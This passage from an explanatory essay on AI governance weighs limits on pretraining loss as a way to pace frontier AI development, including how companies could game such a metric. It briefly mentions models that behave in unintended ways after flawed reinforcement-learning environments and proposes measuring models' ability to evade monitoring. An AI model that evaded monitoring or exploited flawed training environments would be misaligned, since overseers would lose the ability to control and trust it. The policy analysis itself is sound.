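For this purpose, a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee as saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could therefore build much better models while staying under a computing limit. If its better methods lower its loss, however, they count towards a loss limit. Kaplan notes that companies can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

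A limit requires more of the measure than a trend does. To estimate pace, a company only has to measure its own models consistently, because a constant error cancels when one value is subtracted from another. A limit depends on the level itself, so differences between tokenizers and test texts don't cancel. In the invented example above, a limit of 0.80 would stop one of two equally good models. Companies would need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

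A company may also have a strong reason to distort its model's loss if the figure is used to restrict the company, whereas it has no reason to if the figure only describes its progress. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler version would give each such token a probability of one in a million, making the loss on it 13.8. If these tokens made up 1 percent of the text, the average loss would rise by about 0.14, which is nearly enough to raise the loss of the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics to GPT-4's level.

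The letter Z trick would fool nobody, but less obvious tricks may exist. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training methods or the test format to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks this would cost almost nothing.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

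In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out what a definition needs to support limits on computing. Restricting the activity should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies adjust their work to escape the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. A loss limit does moderately well on slowing progress. If Ivanov's estimate carried over, the limit would at most halve the pace, so two years under it would bring about as much progress as one ordinary year, and possibly more, since companies would move effort into whatever it left unrestricted. It does poorly on resistance to evasion. Experts could agree on how to apply it only after settling on a common text and tokenizer.

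In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple limit on pre-training perplexity, under which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They concluded that the limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a better system. They think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

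Kaplan also wants several measures: loss, the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three related figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

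An agreement that uses several measures also has to specify what happens when a model crosses the limit on one but not another. Suppose companies had set limits at a loss of 0.88 and an AECI score of 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the first limit and o3 only the second. A rule that stops development when a model crosses either limit would have stopped both models, while a rule that requires a model to cross both would have stopped neither.
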